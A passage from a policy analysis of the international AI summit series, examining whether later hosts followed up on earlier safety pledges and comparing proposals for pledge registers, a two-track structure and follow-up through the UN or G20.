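The change of agenda explains which subjects got less attention, but hosts also seem to lose interest in any pledge that isn't their own. A host wants its summit to be known for something new, and reporting on a predecessor's initiative takes up space and may reveal a failure. This is an inference from the texts, but it fits more of the record than the alternatives. Each host could start afresh, and nothing in the series obliged it to explain what had happened to the earlier pledges. New members and a new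 American president made starting afresh easier.

### Did later hosts owe anyone continuity?

Campos and Touzet wrote that France, as host of the Paris summit, had departed from the consensus-building of the earlier summits and pushed aside the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report. They worried mostly about the timing, because governments were becoming less attentive to risk just as an investment race was starting, with OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project and $112 billion pledged in France alone. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that people working on AI safety had wrongly expected the hosts to respect the process begun at Bletchley even if their priorities changed.

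The article on eTrade for all describes the same events as a success, in which Paris moved the debate from speculative long-term risks to existing problems such as lost jobs, weak consumer protection and the concentration of markets in a few firms. The two sides barely disagree about what the text says. The article calls the Paris wording on safety commitments "very weak recognition", just short of ignoring them, but presents this as a good thing.

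DFRLab's commentary on the New Delhi summit welcomes India's emphasis on health, farming and education as a useful corrective, and points out that earlier summits were not designed to produce binding rules either. But it criticizes India for creating no means of following up its own declaration.

Much of the dispute depends on whether a summit pledge is a statement of priorities or a promise. The Bletchley Declaration contains both. Later governments were free to set different priorities from those recorded in November 2023, so nobody could reasonably demand that India keep frontier risk at the top of the programme. But a change of priorities doesn't cancel a promise, although a government can withdraw a non-binding one by saying so. It was therefore reasonable to expect the governments that had "resolved" to support a research network to say whether they still did.

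Supporters of the new agenda have their own reasons to want continuity between summits. In May 2026, a workshop brought together more than 65 people from five regions, many from civil society groups that want summits to address biometric surveillance, the use of African data without consent, and data centres' water and energy use. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), an account by one of the organisers, records that the Asian group asked whether anyone would track progress on commitments and carry it forward to Geneva. Participants also wanted Switzerland to continue India's work on access to AI resources and on multilingual AI.

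The early agenda has also become harder to describe as speculative since national leaders called for control of frontier AI in September 2026. Reich (2026), in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*, counted 22 leaders and reported critics' warnings that the plan was a sham solution.

### Taking safety out of the summits

Ó hÉigeartaigh instead concluded from Paris that it would be a mistake to try to steer the New Delhi summit back to Bletchley's goals. He expected that combining extreme risks, economic growth and social harms in one meeting would set advocates for each issue against each other and produce weak results on all three. He wanted safety and security to have their own process, staffed by technical and security experts. The UK and US institutes would begin by testing models before release, and allied countries could join later. Countries on good terms with both China and the West, such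 as Singapore, might then help build a shared understanding of the risks.

He also predicted that Washington would find a narrow process easier to accept because it would not require broad regulation of the economy. Events since then partly support this prediction. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 the American centre for AI standards announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment, after earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, President Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. Although the administration wanted no part in safety declarations, it had accepted something quite close to the Bletchley testing plan.

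It is only part of the plan, though. The order doesn't mention testing, and Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the early access will feed into the centre's evaluations. The arrangements are also between one government and a few companies, whereas the Bletchley governments had intended to share results with countries where a model would be used. A country such as Kenya or Chile, which endorsed Bletchley but has no frontier developer, would have little claim on a process run by the American and British institutes. Such a process would also lack a summit's publicity, which had given companies a deadline for publishing their safety frameworks.

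Campos and Touzet preferred to keep safety as a separate track within the summits and to look for a new forum only if that failed. As a precedent for a new forum, they cited the 1955 Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power. They credited the conference with drawing attention to nuclear safety and opening dialogue across the Cold War divide. The example also supports broad summits to some extent, since the promise of benefits brought rival governments together.

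### Two tracks and a small permanent staff

Velasco and colleagues offered the fullest plan for repairing the summit series, which would split it into two tracks. The first would cover only the governance of advanced AI and bring together the leading developers and countries with major AI capabilities. The second would be open to many more countries and deal with AI in the public interest, with the host setting the agenda. They advised governments to concentrate political declarations on the first track.

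The proposal lists 15 countries and the EU as possible members of the first track. All of them endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and all except China endorsed the Seoul ministers' threshold pledge. The proposal would therefore largely solve the problem of changing membership, since most of the governments reviewing the early pledges would have made them. But it would exclude others that made the same pledges, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Switzerland isn't on the list either, although it endorsed the broad government text at all four summits. It would have to join the first track to host a summit.

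Giving developers a seat would let them answer questions about their frameworks in person, but they would also help shape the body that questions them. Two of the memo's many co-authors worked at Google DeepMind.

Velasco and colleagues proposed preserving the record through a small core team that would stay in place from one summit to the next, with extra staff from each host. Three successive hosts would work together as a troika, and a committee of first-track members would keep a roadmap covering several years. Technical meetings between summits would track earlier commitments. Velasco and colleagues did not propose a full secretariat because they wanted to avoid putting governments off.

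Under the plan, hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a permanent core team could give the next host a complete list of unkept pledges and the host could still leave it out of the declaration. A modest rule would address this, for example requiring the team to publish its own progress report before each summit, whatever the host decides to say.

In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues judged that the summit series had grown but that its informal structure still limited its long-term effect on policy. They repeated their main proposals, which the table compares with what has happened.

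| Proposal, January 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two tracks | Not adopted; proposed again |
| Core team that stays between summits | Secretariat still ad hoc |
| Hosts chosen two years ahead | Geneva named 16 months ahead, the United Arab Emirates about two years ahead |
| Successive hosts work together | Switzerland prepared its bid with India |
| Shared agenda over several years | Host still sets the agenda |
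| Technical meetings between summits | Proposed again |

Hosting arrangements have progressed. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes close collaboration with India before the New Delhi summit. At that summit, the Swiss president said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates as the 2028 host, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). India, Switzerland and the Emirates could form a troika without any new agreement. The arrangement still looks unsettled, because Swiss officials told the May workshop only that the Emirates and Japan had "expressed interest" in hosting future summits.

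After Paris, Henry de Zoete, a co-author of the memo who had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley, went further. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* quotes him as wanting a summit every six months, because developers were by then releasing new models every quarter. The summits have instead become less frequent, with 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva. More frequent summits would bring earlier deadlines but, judging by past summits, also more pledges for the next host to ignore. Holding meetings between summits only to check progress would be cheaper and probably more useful.

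### Registers and progress reports

Participants in the May workshop proposed something simpler, a public register in which every commitment has a named owner and a timeline, with a review halfway between summits and some independent monitoring. The Global Network Initiative lists three models they discussed: the traffic-light tracking used with the UN's periodic human rights reviews, the initiative's own accountability framework, and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which promotes openness about revenue from oil, gas and minerals. The Asian group suggested that anyone proposing a summit session should have to name an owner and a review process for any commitment it produces.

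Giving each pledge a named owner would make the most difference, since most of the pledges that lasted had one. The host could also publish a register of pledges on the summit's website without anyone else's consent, even if ninety governments could never agree on a paragraph assessing their own performance.

Partnership on AI may be the first to report on the earlier pledges, since it has promised to track all four summits. It also planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. But it does not appear to have published any findings on the pledges, and its hub will not open until spring 2027, leaving officials only a few weeks to respond before the Geneva summit. As an outside group, it also can't require governments to explain themselves.

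The Nuclear Security Summits show that governments will sometimes report on their own progress. Barack Obama began the series in Washington in 2010 to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, and about fifty countries took part in the meetings that followed in Seoul, The Hague and Washington again in 2016. Leaders brought national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts", such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium or ratifying a treaty. Governments also submitted national reports on what they had done since the last meeting. The series had no permanent secretariat. Officials representing each leader prepared the summits and continued the work between them.

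The AI summits could collect progress reports without a new institution, as the Nuclear Security Summits did, but it would be harder for them. The nuclear series kept to one subject and a fairly steady guest list, and Obama was president from the first summit to the last. Its pledges were also typically national, so each government knew what it had to report. Most AI summit pledges are collective, and a government asked to report on "an international network" could truthfully describe what other countries had done. Governments reporting on themselves can also write at length about their successes and leave out the rest. The nuclear reports also depended on the summits continuing. When the series ended in 2016, its leaders handed action plans to the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency, Interpol and two other bodies, but they no longer had a regular meeting at which they had to show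 one another their progress.

### What Switzerland has announced

Swiss officials have spoken more about continuity than their French or Indian predecessors did. The summit declaration dated 19 February 2026 named no earlier summit. The next day, a Swiss ambassador told the audience in New Delhi that Geneva would build on the outcomes of Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. He also promised not to duplicate processes that already work (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). According to Global Network Initiative, his office told a workshop in May that it wanted to help establish continuity for the summits' outcomes and was considering how to institutionalise the series.

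The formal announcements are vaguer. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the project, and aims for initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit". Neither this announcement nor the notice BAKOM published two days later mentions reviewing what earlier summits promised. BAKOM's notice invites governments, companies, researchers and civil society to a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva", where anyone who wants a review could raise it.

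The Swiss government has received plenty of advice to do more. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a round table and 52 substantive written submissions, and reports "clear frustration" with summits that produce principles without implementation. It recommends a few practical results backed by a credible follow-up mechanism. But most of the results it lists are new, such as audit templates, AI literacy frameworks and tools for small businesses. A summit could deliver all of these without examining earlier pledges, as New Delhi did with its platforms and charters.

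Swiss politicians are pressing for something closer to the Bletchley agenda. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that in October, members of every parliamentary group called for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit. In November the government rejected a first motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the motion's aim (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). Twelve days later, a Green member of parliament wrote that the government supported a cross-party motion, apparently a different one, asking for more ambition and more money.

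In *Parldigi direkt*, the politician Andrey (2026) wants the Geneva summit to lay an international foundation for handling extreme risks, like those that already exist for nuclear energy and systemically important banks. He doesn't mention that Switzerland and 26 other countries had planned in Seoul to identify thresholds for severe AI risk. Mentioning it would strengthen his demand, because he could then ask his own government what it had done about that plan and why it should start over.

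Switzerland is in a good position to report on earlier pledges because it endorsed all four broad texts. It could publish a short account of its own record before the summit and invite others to do the same. The government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and a register of seventeen pledges would add very little to that.

### The UN and the G20

The other forums that might follow up on summit pledges have not offered to do so. The UN's Global Dialogue has the administrative support that the summits lack. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre of global AI policy* describes a joint secretariat drawn from the secretary-general's office, the UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO. At the first session, in July 2026, governments discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety,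 and human rights. Tanner and colleagues' account of the agenda includes no session for governments to report on earlier pledges, and some participants in a discussion they summarised found the talks abstract.

The dialogue's mandate also covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. It will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both the dialogue and the scientific panel. The review may therefore cover the one summit pledge that the Paris endorsers took from the UN, but there is no obvious reason for it to cover the others. The panel, which has three years to work, is preparing a brief on the effectiveness of governance instruments. The brief could cover summit pledges, although the panel's co-chairs refuse to make policy recommendations for fear of politicising the evidence.

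In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The four subjects don't include checking whether governments keep their own promises, though negotiators could add that. The G20 does have an advantage over the AI summits, because the G20 Research Group in Toronto could score each member on any commitments that leaders adopt from the compact in their 2027 declaration, even if the compact doesn't provide for a review.
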